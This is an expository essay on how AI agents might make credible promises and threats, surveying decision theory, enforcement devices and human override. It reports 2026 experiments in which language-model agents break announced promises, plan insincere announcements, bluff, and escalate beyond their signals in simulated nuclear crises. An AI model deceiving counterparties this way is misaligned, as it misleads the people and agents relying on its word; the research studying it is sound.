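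Dai illustrates this with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays when it sees heads, although by then it has nothing to gain.

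Comparing whole policies matters because Dai's first version, which chose each action separately, could settle for a worse outcome than the agent could have had. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the example of an agent that sees a coin toss and then chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that considers each side of the coin separately may take $10 because it expects to take $10 on the other side too. An agent that compares complete policies sees that taking $20 on both sides is best.

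Applied to the earlier cases, the theory gives these results, where *p* is again the chance that B gives in to the threat:

| Case | Policy of following through | Policy of not following through | What an updateless agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin | $900,000 | $0 | drinks |
| Promise game | 2 | 0 | returns the help |
| Threat game | 3*p* | 1 | switches off the pump if *p* is above one third |

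These figures assume that the scanner or B can tell which policy the agent has. If B can't, A might get 3 from a policy of keeping the week, and an updateless agent would then break its word as readily as any other agent.

In the threat game, the theory agrees with Gauthier's original view, which he later abandoned. The LessWrong article openly accepts this and says it is rational to be someone who carries out costly threats, as long as people rarely defy such a person. The theory therefore drops the requirement of subgame perfection.

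A resolute agent carries out a plan it adopted, whereas an updateless agent acts as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make, including those it never thought of. If A is updateless, B may therefore find no record of a promise and no moment when A became bound. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, treats resolving to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment in itself.

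Critics object that the agent may stick to a policy that has clearly gone wrong. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* discusses a test case for functional decision theory, a close relative. An agent must take one of two transparent boxes, and the left one visibly contains a live bomb. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because it expected the agent to take the right box. The theory recommends taking the left box, since an agent with that policy would almost always have found it empty. But the agent facing the bomb doesn't benefit from this, just as Parfit's islander gains nothing by dying for a coconut.

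A related dispute is about how much the agent should let itself learn. In a discussion of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, because it responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that what the past self would have wanted depends on its early beliefs, which may be poor. Suppose A starts out 90% confident that neighbours give in to threats, and decides to ignore any sign that a particular neighbour is stubborn, since neighbours could fake such signs. If B really never gives in, A floods its own cellar every time and gets 0 when it could have had 1.

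It is also unclear whose past preferences should count when the agent is an AI. A comment under Dai's post considers a simpler rule, under which an AI does what its creator would have wanted. If the creator would rather defect in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent who can't see the AI's code, the AI would defect too. To predict an agent like that, B needs to know what its creator wanted.

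Just telling a language model to be updateless doesn't give it this procedure. A model can announce that it follows the theory without following it, and if the instruction sits in its context, a summary can delete it. The LessWrong article adds that a full version needs a theory of logical uncertainty, which assigns probabilities to mathematical facts the agent hasn't yet worked out, and that researchers have not properly formalised this.

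### Trained dispositions and changed values

MacIntosh's solution was for A to come to value keeping its commitments for its own sake. He had to argue that a person could do this by reasoning alone, but a developer can train a model to behave as if it had such a value. Training can also be selective in a way that updateless decision theory is not, since a developer could reward a model both for keeping promises and for dropping threats.

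However, a model brings the same trained disposition to every deal, and A can't acquire a new one for a single harvest. Developers may also forbid agents to change their own values. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a company that allows such changes only with human approval, to keep its AI from drifting away from what people intended. This rule would stop agents from taking MacIntosh's route, even when the change in values was meant to make conflict less destructive.

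An owner can get a similar effect by choosing a delegate with different aims. Leskelä cites economic work on managers whose job is to keep a company in a market regardless of profit. A rival has less to gain by threatening such a manager with a price war. But this works only if the rival can see the manager's aims and believes that the owner won't replace him. An AI delegate's aims are hard to see. Leskelä points out that others may be able to interpret some of an agent's decisions and still be unable to predict what it will do in a particular negotiation. She suggests training a delegate for one negotiation only, in full view of the other side, though it might then lack the general competence to carry out what it agreed to.

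### Removing options

Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* describes precommitment devices as changing either an agent's options or its incentives. Resolute choice leaves both unchanged. So if an agent uses a device, the other party can examine the device and doesn't need to know how the agent thinks.

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) designed a device of this kind for AI agents. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which controls all its access to the outside world. The parties write in a formal language what must remain true throughout the job. For each tool use, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to these terms, and the Airlock lets the action through only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, so the parties can leave the finding to an agent they don't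 trust.

In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The agent may spend at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels that an agreed AI judge has rated 7 out of 10 or better, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agency commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel lacks the required rating. A fraudulent email then tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and this fails too. When the agent proves that it has booked every night and obtained the visa, the Airlock releases a 300-euro fee, which the family can't withhold. If the agency hasn't finished within 30 days, the family gets the fee back.

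The researchers prove that the terms hold for any agent, even a malicious one. The family and the agency still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does, and the terms they wrote have to match what they meant. The Airlock also can't make an agent act. An agent that does nothing breaks no terms and merely goes unpaid, so the Airlock is better at guaranteeing what an agent won't do than what it will do.

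Despite that limit, the Airlock could still be used for threats. In the pump game, A threatens to refuse to pay for the pump alone. The farmer could have the Airlock reject any payment above A's half of the cost and show B the terms. A then couldn't give in, but the farmer could still pay the rest from another account. To rely on the commitment, B has to know that it covers the farmer's money as well as his agent.

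The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that an agent could also commit by using a subagent that follows fixed instructions others can audit. A could put its harvester under the control of a simple program that works B's field for a week and accepts no new orders. An agent can also remove an option by forgetting, if it can prove that it has forgotten. *Conditional Recall* (2025) examines a hypothetical pill that erases chosen memories under agreed conditions, and concludes that artificial agents could realistically have this ability. Such forgetting could replace some commitments that now depend on the legal system, at lower cost.

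When others enforce a commitment, the agent can still break its word, but there is a penalty afterwards. The owner normally has to pay it because, as Ciliberto and colleagues note, the law doesn't generally treat an AI agent as a person who can answer for a breach. Enforcers also tend to be more willing to back promises than threats. Leskelä observes that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract to kill his hostages.

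### Copies, updates and retraining

A farmer who regrets A's promise can start a fresh copy of A that has no record of it. The copy has the same training and decides in the same way, but it doesn't have A's plan to keep the promise. B could argue that the copy is the same agent and is bound by the same promise, but that would be hard to settle and wouldn't bring in the harvest. B would do better to have the commitment attached to something the farmer can't duplicate, such as the harvester or his bank account.

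Copies of an agent can also together promise more than they can deliver. If ten copies of A negotiate with ten neighbours, each may sincerely promise the same week. And an agent with a bad record can return under a new name, which is why *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says reputation works only if agents have persistent identities.

Developers replace models often, and each replacement can change an agent's behaviour. The new model may inherit an agent's stored plan but give it less weight. Training meant to improve something else may also remove a disposition to keep promises. Every agent built on the model would then become less reliable at once, which could affect thousands of counterparties.

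*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the related problem of when agents keep their properties over time. It sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory. Such results could reassure B that A wouldn't choose to become an agent that breaks promises. But A's developer decides whether to change A, and may have reasons that have nothing to do with B.

| What holds the commitment | A summary replaces the context | The owner starts a fresh copy | The developer replaces or retrains the model | The owner halts the agent |
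|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in memory | may be lost | lost unless someone copies it | survives if the new model follows it | not carried out |
| Decision procedure or trained disposition | survives, but the agent may forget what it promised | survives, but the copy doesn't know of the promise | may be lost | not carried out |
| Removal of options | survives | survives if it binds the machine or the money | survives | an automatic device still acts, and a deposit is still at risk |
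| Enforcement by others | survives | survives if the enforcer can trace the owner | survives | the owner may still have to pay |

The bottom two kinds of commitment last longer because they lie outside the agent, which also makes them harder to correct when they turn out to be mistakes.

### Whether humans can call it off

If the farmer can overrule A, B has to predict the farmer. Even if A always keeps its word when left alone, the farmer gains 1 by ordering A to keep its week once B has helped. Since B needs a better than one-in-three chance of getting its week back, it should refuse to help if it thinks the farmer would interfere more than two thirds of the time, however reliable A is. The same holds for the pump, because the farmer would rather pay alone than have a flooded cellar, and B knows that he can call A off.

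Commitments that no human can undo let strangers deal with each other without having to investigate the people behind each agent. They also protect the owner from pressure, because B gains nothing by pleading with a farmer who can't intervene.

Commitments that no one can override are risky because an agent may misread its instructions or believe a forged message. Suppose A threatens to punish B if B stops paying. The threat always deters B, which brings A 3, but carrying it out would leave A 500 worse off. If A wrongly concludes one time in a hundred that B has stopped paying, the threat is worth 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 500, or about −2. If a human catches nine out of ten of these errors, its value rises to about 2.5. But a human who can stop the agent in those cases can also stop it when B really has stopped paying, and B may count on that, which would weaken the threat.

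The argument against irrevocable commitments seems to me stronger for threats than for promises.

An owner who can revoke an AI agent's promise often has good reasons not to. The owner may have a local reputation and assets that a court can reach, and both make the agent's promises more believable. They do little for its threats, since courts rarely help people carry out threats. The agent gains little credibility from an owner who is anonymous, penniless or beyond the courts' reach.

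The timing of human control also affects a commitment's credibility. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that an agent get its owner's explicit approval before committing to anything irreversible or of high value. This approval doesn't weaken the commitment, because the owner decides before B relies on it. It also recommends cancellation periods for high-value commitments, which do weaken them, because B can't count on the promise until the period ends. The document adds that people can contest or unwind an agreement only at human speed, which may be too slow for agents that trade in seconds.

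Another possibility is to let the owner stop the agent but charge him for it. Suppose the farmer loses a deposit of 2 whenever he overrules A. Like A's own deposits of 2, this makes both the promise and the threat over the pump credible. But if his own crop were about to rot and returning the help would cost him 50, he would give up the deposit and overrule A. He would also give it up to stop a threat that would cost him 500 if carried out.

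A limited deposit supports modest commitments and still lets the owner stop disastrous ones. It doesn't protect anyone from an owner who is rich and reckless enough to stake more than he would lose in the disaster. It also doesn't help when the harm falls mainly on other people, because the owner has less reason to pay to prevent it.

### Range, design and cost

Leskelä proposes three criteria for comparing ways to commit. A method should be generally programmable, meaning that an agent can use it for a wide range of agreements. It should depend little on how developers happen to build AI systems, and it should take few resources relative to what the parties gain. She finds no method that clearly meets all three.

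Announcements and stored plans do well on every criterion because any agent that uses language can make them about anything with almost no effort. They fail because they bind the agent too weakly, and the criteria don't measure how strongly a commitment binds.

Decision procedures do worst on the second criterion. Leskelä recalls that early writers on AI safety often expected advanced AI to have a compact design that other agents could read. Large trained networks have no such design, so B can't easily confirm that A follows updateless decision theory or any other procedure. Even with a map of all 302 neurons of a small roundworm, scientists still can't explain most of what it does. Leskelä considers having a much more capable system examine agents and vouch for their intentions, but doubts that this would be affordable. Trained dispositions are also hard to check, although a developer can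 spread the cost of training and testing over every deal the model makes.

Removing options is the kind of commitment that depends least on the agent's design. Leskelä expected simple automatic mechanisms to suit destructive threats, but thought they probably couldn't represent most of the agreements worth making. The travel contract partly addresses her doubt, since it covers a budget, a confidential document and even a judgement of quality. Someone still has to write the terms formally, which Ciliberto and colleagues call a substantial task, though they expect reusable templates to reduce the work. So far they have developed the method for one agent under one contract.

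Enforcement by others is the best way to handle vague terms, because a judge can decide what the parties meant. It also works with any kind of agent. But it costs too much for small deals, and it requires someone with power over both parties. There might be no one with such power over the most powerful AI systems.

The party a commitment is aimed at must also make an effort to check it, and Leskelä argues that this favours promises over threats. B will gladly inspect A's escrow account if doing so could get B's harvest in. But B has no such reason to help A prove that a threat is real, and may do better by refusing to look. Simple devices are the exception because the other party can hardly avoid seeing them, as when a driver throws the steering wheel out of the car window.

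## Whether language-model agents keep promises that nothing enforces

B will often have only A's word, with nothing to inspect and no deposit to hold. B has some reason to trust that word if agents like A usually keep their promises, even when they could gain by breaking them. Several experiments published in 2026 measured how often language models keep their word when no contract, judge or deposit penalises them for breaking it.

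### Announcements written for the model

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games. The players first announced what they would do, then all chose privately and simultaneously.

| Game | Each player chooses | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | a cheap or an expensive dish | 5 for the cheap dish or 10 for the expensive one, minus an equal share of the bill (the dishes cost 2 and 8) |
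| Public Goods | how many of its 5 tokens to put in a pool | the tokens it keeps, plus an equal share of the pool, which grows by half |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | to volunteer or not | 0 for volunteering, 1 for leaving it to someone else, −5 if nobody volunteers |
| El Farol Bar | to go to the bar or stay home | 10 for going if fewer than half go, −5 for going otherwise, 0 for staying home |
| Tragedy of the Commons | to catch 0 to 5 fish | its catch, or 0 if the group takes more than three fish per player |
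| Weakest Link | an effort from 0 to 5 | 3 times the lowest effort in the group, minus 2 times its own |

Players can always do what they announced, unlike the agents that made Tang and colleagues' empty commitments.

Only one player in each game was a model. The researchers wrote every player's announcement, including the model's, and tested every possible combination for groups of three to five. The model might read that it had publicly announced a catch of two fish and that both other players had announced four. It then chose how many to catch. The researchers asked each model five times and took its most common answer.

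On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B, a small model, to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Group size made almost no difference.

The average overstates the problem, because many of these announcements were not promises that anyone would want kept. In the fishing example, three players can safely take nine fish between them. If the model keeps its word and takes two while the others take four each, the total is ten, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. If the model takes one instead, the total is nine and everyone keeps their catch. Shi and colleagues therefore sort departures from announcements by their effects on the model and on the group, then count how often a model made each kind of departure when it had the chance.

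| Kind of departure | Effect on the model | Effect on the group | How often models took the opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | gains | no worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | gains | worse off | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | does not gain | better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | does not gain | no better off | 19.3% |

Catching one fish is a win-win departure, and catching none is an altruistic one, because it saves the lake but leaves the model with the same 0 as keeping its word. Selfish departures come closest to what B fears from A, and on average the models made them in 38.4% of the cases where they could.

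The sorting assumes that everyone else does what they announced. Suppose two of three players announce that they will volunteer. Each can back out to get 1 instead of 0, reasoning that the other will still volunteer. Either departure alone counts as win-win, but if both players back out, all three get −5.

Some models seem to have ignored their own announcements. In the Diner's Dilemma, the expensive dish gives a higher payoff whatever the others order. A model that always ordered it would contradict half of its announcements, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini both contradicted 50% of theirs. A model that never gave anything in Public Goods would contradict five of the six possible announcements, or 83%, and both models contradicted 83% of theirs.

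By contrast, Qwen3-30B always contributed the amount it had supposedly announced. But it also stuck to its announcement at least 94% of the time in the Weakest Link, where it could often have avoided wasted effort without harming anyone, so it may have been repeating the number it was shown.

### What the models wrote about their choices

Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, grade the reasoning behind 20,428 cases in which a model departed from its announcement. In half of these cases, the model did not mention the announcement in its reasoning. In 4%, it mentioned the announcement but did not acknowledge departing from it, and in 30% it acknowledged this only in neutral terms, such as reconsidering. In the remaining 16%, the model either described its action as something like lying or breaking a promise, or reasoned about using announcements strategically. The researchers conclude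 that most of the models' promise-breaking looks like unreflective pursuit of payoffs rather than deliberate deceit.

Without two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, the share of departures whose reasoning never mentions the announcement drops from 50% to 38%. GPT-5-mini left it out in 83% of its departures, compared with 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt also asked only for "brief reasoning", and some companies filter the reasoning their models show, so a model may have taken the announcement into account without mentioning it. The written reasoning doesn't always match the choice either. In one case, Qwen3-30B's reasoning supported keeping its commitment to catch no fish, but its recorded choice was to catch five.

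The prompt offers a simpler explanation for many of the breaches, since it includes the line "Your goal is to maximize your final payout." A model that breaks its word to earn more is following that instruction. The result is still relevant because owners will often tell their agents to get the best deal they can. But the researchers did not run the games without this instruction, so the result shows only how models behave when told to put payoffs first.

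Another problem is that the models did not choose their promises. The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same temptations, and they expect that models willing to break assigned promises would probably break their own too. They may be right, but a model that has just read what it supposedly announced has not decided what to do, so in Bratman's terms it has no intention to abandon. To learn whether an agent meant its promise, an experimenter has to know what the agent was planning when it made the promise.

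### Insincere promises and unstable ones

A follow-up experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), recorded those plans. It put groups of five agents through ten rounds of the same six games, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan for what it would do and say. The agents then announced their choices in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements, before making their real choices in private. After each round they saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness.

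A broken promise was insincere if the agent's plan already differed from its announcement, and unstable if the plan matched the announcement but the agent then did something else. The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke when all five ran on the same model and, in brackets, the share of those breaches that were already in the plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
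|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
| Public Goods | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% (76%) | 0.0% | 25.0% (75%) |

Across all the games, about 79% of the breaches were planned. But no model had a fixed level of honesty. Claude ranged from 0.0% to 61.9%, GPT-5.2 from 15.3% to 96.7%, and Llama from 10.1% to 98.6%.

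Claude's perfect record in the Weakest Link is the best of these figures, but it required no sacrifice, because once everyone expects full effort, full effort is also each player's best choice. Llama's record in the Diner's Dilemma is the worst, but its breaches did the group no harm. Its agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so they averaged 2.99 a round, almost the 3 that full cooperation brings. Yet they rated one another's trustworthiness at only 1.07 out of 5.

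GPT-5.2 shows the difference between insincere and unstable promises most clearly. Suppose B could read GPT-5.2's plan, as Kavka's billionaire could scan Nora's brain at midnight. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 did what it had planned 99.9% of the time, so reading its plans would have exposed nearly every false promise. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, it followed its plan only 54% of the time. It kept 65% of the announcements that matched its plan and 93% of those that contradicted it, so if B had trusted only the announcements that matched the plan, B would have trusted the ones GPT-5.2 kept less often.

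The structure of the games may explain this. The expensive dish gives a higher payoff whatever the others order, so an agent that plans to order it has no reason to change its plan after hearing their announcements. Volunteering is worthwhile only if nobody else will do it, and agents learn what the others intend only after making their own plans. An agent may sincerely plan and announce that it will volunteer, then drop out after hearing two others offer. Another may plan not to volunteer, hear no offers, and change its plan before announcing that it will. The researchers' method counts that announcement as contradicting the plan, even though it may be sincere.

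Some of this is the reasonable reconsideration that Bratman allows for. An agent may have planned from the start to volunteer unless someone else did. The classification would still count dropping out as unplanned, because it compares only the intended action with the later choice. But an agent with that plan should have announced the condition along with the offer. The others heard an unconditional offer, and if they relied on it, everyone was worse off. GPT-5.2 agents averaged −0.73 a round in this game, though each would have received 0 if all had volunteered.

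Claude and Llama did worse in the first round, when 60% of the Claude agents and 98% of the Llama agents announced that they would volunteer and then did not. Nobody volunteered in any of their groups, so every agent got −5.

### How far to trust the plans

Shi and colleagues caution that a model's written plan is generated text and may not reflect the process that produces its choice. Their procedure could also have made the models look more consistent than they are. Each agent saw its private plan again at the final choice, so an agent that had written "announce cheap, order expensive" may have ordered the expensive dish partly because it was following that text. The planning prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which hints that the two might differ. As in the one-shot experiment, the agents were told to maximise their payout.

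The researchers could test the first of these worries by hiding the plan when A makes its final choice. But whether the plan causes the action may not matter to B, who wants to predict what A will do. In the Diner's Dilemma, the plan predicts this almost perfectly. The Volunteer's Dilemma is more troubling because even an honest and complete report of A's present intention would predict A's action poorly.

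### Honesty without cooperation

In several games the agents broke their word less often as they went on playing. In Public Goods, the rate at which GPT-5.2 did so fell from 97% in the first round to 5% in the last, and Claude's fell from 100% to 8%. GPT-5.2's drop doesn't show that it learned to keep promises, because by the last round it had mostly stopped making them. The average payoff in this game is 5 plus half the average contribution, and GPT-5.2's average payoff in the last round was 5.03, so its agents were contributing almost nothing. By then they were truthfully announcing that they would give nothing, which was what their incentives already favored.

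Claude's average in the last round was 6.07, which implies contributions of about two tokens out of five. Its agents cooperated more in this game as they became more honest. In the Diner's Dilemma, their breach rate dropped from 100% to 6% after a single round, but they still failed to cooperate, ordering the expensive dish almost every time.

In some games, GPT-5.2 didn't keep its word any more often in later rounds. It broke at least 90% of its announcements in every round of the Diner's Dilemma, and the share it broke in the Volunteer's Dilemma rose from 10% in the first round to 33% in the last.

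B therefore has to distinguish an agent that keeps its promises from one that has stopped promising anything useful. Both rarely break their announcements, but only the first will return B's help with the harvest.

### When models read announcements differently

Shi and colleagues also placed single agents among four agents that ran on a different model. In the Diner's Dilemma, a Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 a round, while the GPT-5.2 agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, Llama averaged 0.02 and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both earned 2.00.

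The researchers' explanation is that Llama treats another agent's announcement of the cheap dish as a commitment and orders the cheap dish in response, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude treat such announcements as nonbinding and order the expensive one. This possibility matters for companies whose agents run on different models, because one agent could rely on a statement that the other never treated as binding.

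The explanation fits the GPT-5.2 groups reasonably well, since the GPT-5.2 agents there broke 79% of their announcements, but it fits the Claude groups less well, since the Claude agents broke only 14% of theirs. The average payoffs in the Claude groups are what we would see if Claude always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one about half the time. So Claude mostly told the truth about ordering the expensive dish, and Llama often ordered the cheap one anyway. Llama also often ordered the cheap dish in all-Llama groups, where every agent announced the expensive one, so it may tend to order the cheap dish whatever the other agents announce.

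When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, however, the Llama agents earned 2.85 more per round than the GPT-5.2 agents. Running the same groups without announcements would show how much of the gap comes from misplaced trust.

### Promises in the agents' own words

Agents look more reliable in an experiment that let them write their own messages. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played 20 rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens each per round. Qwen Plus made 143 promises to contribute a specific amount and broke 13.3% of them, about ten times the rate of any other model. The researchers allowed for rounding and vague wording, which lowers the figure a little. Qwen Plus was less honest in other versions of the game, and its rate of deceptive messages reached 33.5% when all messages were public.

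Public messages also raised the share of turns in which agents contributed anything, from 59% without communication to 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from giving 10 tokens to giving all 20. Each token returns only 0.32 to the agent that gives it, so an agent that gives 20 instead of none ends the round 13.6 tokens worse off. Private messages helped less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed less often with private messages alone than with no communication at all.

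Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the nine models in the one-shot experiment, where it gave less than its assigned announcement in 42% to 49% of the Public Goods cases. It may be more likely to keep promises it made itself. It may also have been less likely to cheat when its partners could respond in later rounds. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether either explanation is right.

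All of these experiments used models released before mid-2026. The same model could go from perfect honesty to breaking most of its announcements when only the game changed, so the figures are a poor basis for predicting what newer models will do.

### Whether models carry out threats

An agent can also use an announcement to make others give way. In the El Farol Bar game, Llama agents repeatedly announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home. If the others had believed them, this would have worked like a demand for 60 in the demand game, because staying home is the better choice when enough others are going. In all-Llama groups every agent did this, so the bar was almost always empty and the agents earned about 0. A single Claude agent among four Llama agents often went despite their announcements and averaged 7.40.

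In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied threats with far higher stakes by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model gave a public signal of its intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be milder or more aggressive.

| Model | Did roughly what it signalled | Went further | Held back |
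|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

How reliably Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they signalled depended on the situation. Claude matched its signals 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but once a crisis had reached nuclear levels, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had signalled. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of these, it had done less than it signalled so often that Gemini concluded it was bluffing and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn.

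*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) also reports false threats, in a simulation where agents competed for resources and could declare their next attack in advance. The agents made false declarations even without permission to lie. When given permission, they mainly bluffed and misdirected more, with little increase in outright betrayal.

None of this shows whether a model would switch off the pump. Most of the signals in Payne's study were statements of intent rather than threats conditional on the opponent's actions, and aggression could win territory, so a model that followed through was often serving its own interests. A cleaner test would have an agent make a threat and the other side refuse to comply. The agent would then choose between dropping the threat and carrying it out, which would leave it worse off, with no later rounds in which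 a tough reputation could help it.

Payne's games do give some evidence about whether opponents give in to threats. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when they were losing. After a model used tactical nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated in only 4 of 28 cases. Payne also found that conflicts escalated faster when both sides considered each other credible. Against opponents that back down so rarely, a threat might not be worth making even if A was certain to carry it out.

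## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

The models in those experiments faced no penalty for breaking their word. An agent has more reason to keep a promise when something outside it penalizes cheating, such as a partner it will meet again or a contract with a fine. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared four such arrangements, first in theory and then with language models. One of its games is the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here: 2 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0.

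### Meeting again

Suppose that after every round there is a chance δ that A and B will play another. Both follow a rule known as the grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. If A keeps cooperating, it expects

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

If it defects now, it gets 3 once and 1 in every later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ)

If we multiply both by 1 − δ, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, that is, when δ is at least one half. A gains 1 today by defecting but loses 1 in every later round, so it should cooperate if it expects at least one later round on average. When the chance of another round is 80%, A expects four later rounds.

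The players must not know which round is the last, or cooperation unravels from the end as it did when A and B played twice. The retaliation is credible, unlike A's threat to flood its own cellar. Once B has switched to defecting for good, A's best reply is to defect too, so neither loses anything by punishing the other. But under the grim trigger, if B mistakes even one cooperative move for a defection, the two never cooperate again.

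### Records that strangers can read

If A will never meet B again, it may still cooperate because its later partners can see how it treated B. If A cheats B, a later partner C retaliates. The calculation is the same as before, provided that C reads A's record and acts on it.

A record of A's own moves is not quite enough. Suppose C punishes A by defecting, and D later sees that defection on C's record. If D can't tell whether C was cheating or punishing a cheat, D will punish C either way, and C would have done better not to punish A. One solution is a rule that an agent loses its good standing only by defecting against a partner in good standing. To apply the rule, D has to know what C did, to whom, and what that partner had done before.

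### Handing over the move

A mediator is a third party that will choose an agent's move if the agent asks. Under its public rule, it cooperates for both agents if both delegate to it, and if only one does, it defects for that agent.

If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too, but only 1 by defecting on its own, because the mediator then defects for B. If A delegates and B doesn't, the mediator defects for A, which is A's best move anyway. So A never does worse by delegating than by defecting, and it does better if B delegates. The mediator gives both players the conditional commitment they needed, to cooperate only if the other does. It only has to check who has delegated, whereas an arbiter might inspect the agents themselves.

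### Paying for defection

Under a contract, the players agree in advance that anyone who defects pays the other. With a payment of 1.5, the game becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1.5 by cooperating, because B compensates A, and 1 by defecting, because the two payments cancel out. Cooperating is now best for A whatever B does, and this is true for any payment above 1.

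The contract takes effect only if both players accept it. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by Jackson and Wilkie that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma will not cooperate if each can only commit to payments unilaterally. The contract also requires something the players can transfer. Money usually works, but a player who gives up an object with sentimental value may lose more than the other player gains.

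### What six models did

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models played

- a three-player Public Goods game,
- the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 and the one who undercuts the other gains at its expense, and
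- a Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to invest more with the other, who decides whether to share the returns.

The researchers told every model to maximise its own points and ran every match-up three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions. In the repeated games, the chance of another round was 80% and players saw only the last three rounds. That history is still enough to support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a defector would gain 1 point but lose about 1.95 (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51) over three rounds of retaliation. For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design and the group voted for one.

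In the table, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. Under one kind of reputation, players saw only their partner's past games, and under the other they also saw the past games of that partner's earlier partners.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
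| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's games | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any arrangement, only GPT-4o cooperated at all often. Contracts did best on average, mainly because of their lead in Public Goods. Repetition did nearly as well as contracts in the Prisoner's Dilemma and did best in the Trust Game.

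The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually move to the models that earn more. All six models start with equal shares of the population, and the better earners' shares grow over 1,000 steps. No model changes its behaviour. The population becomes more cooperative because the models that handled an arrangement badly, often GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, lose their users. Without an arrangement, the cooperators lose theirs instead. Tewolde and colleagues could not run this simulation for reputation, because players in that setting changed partners every round.

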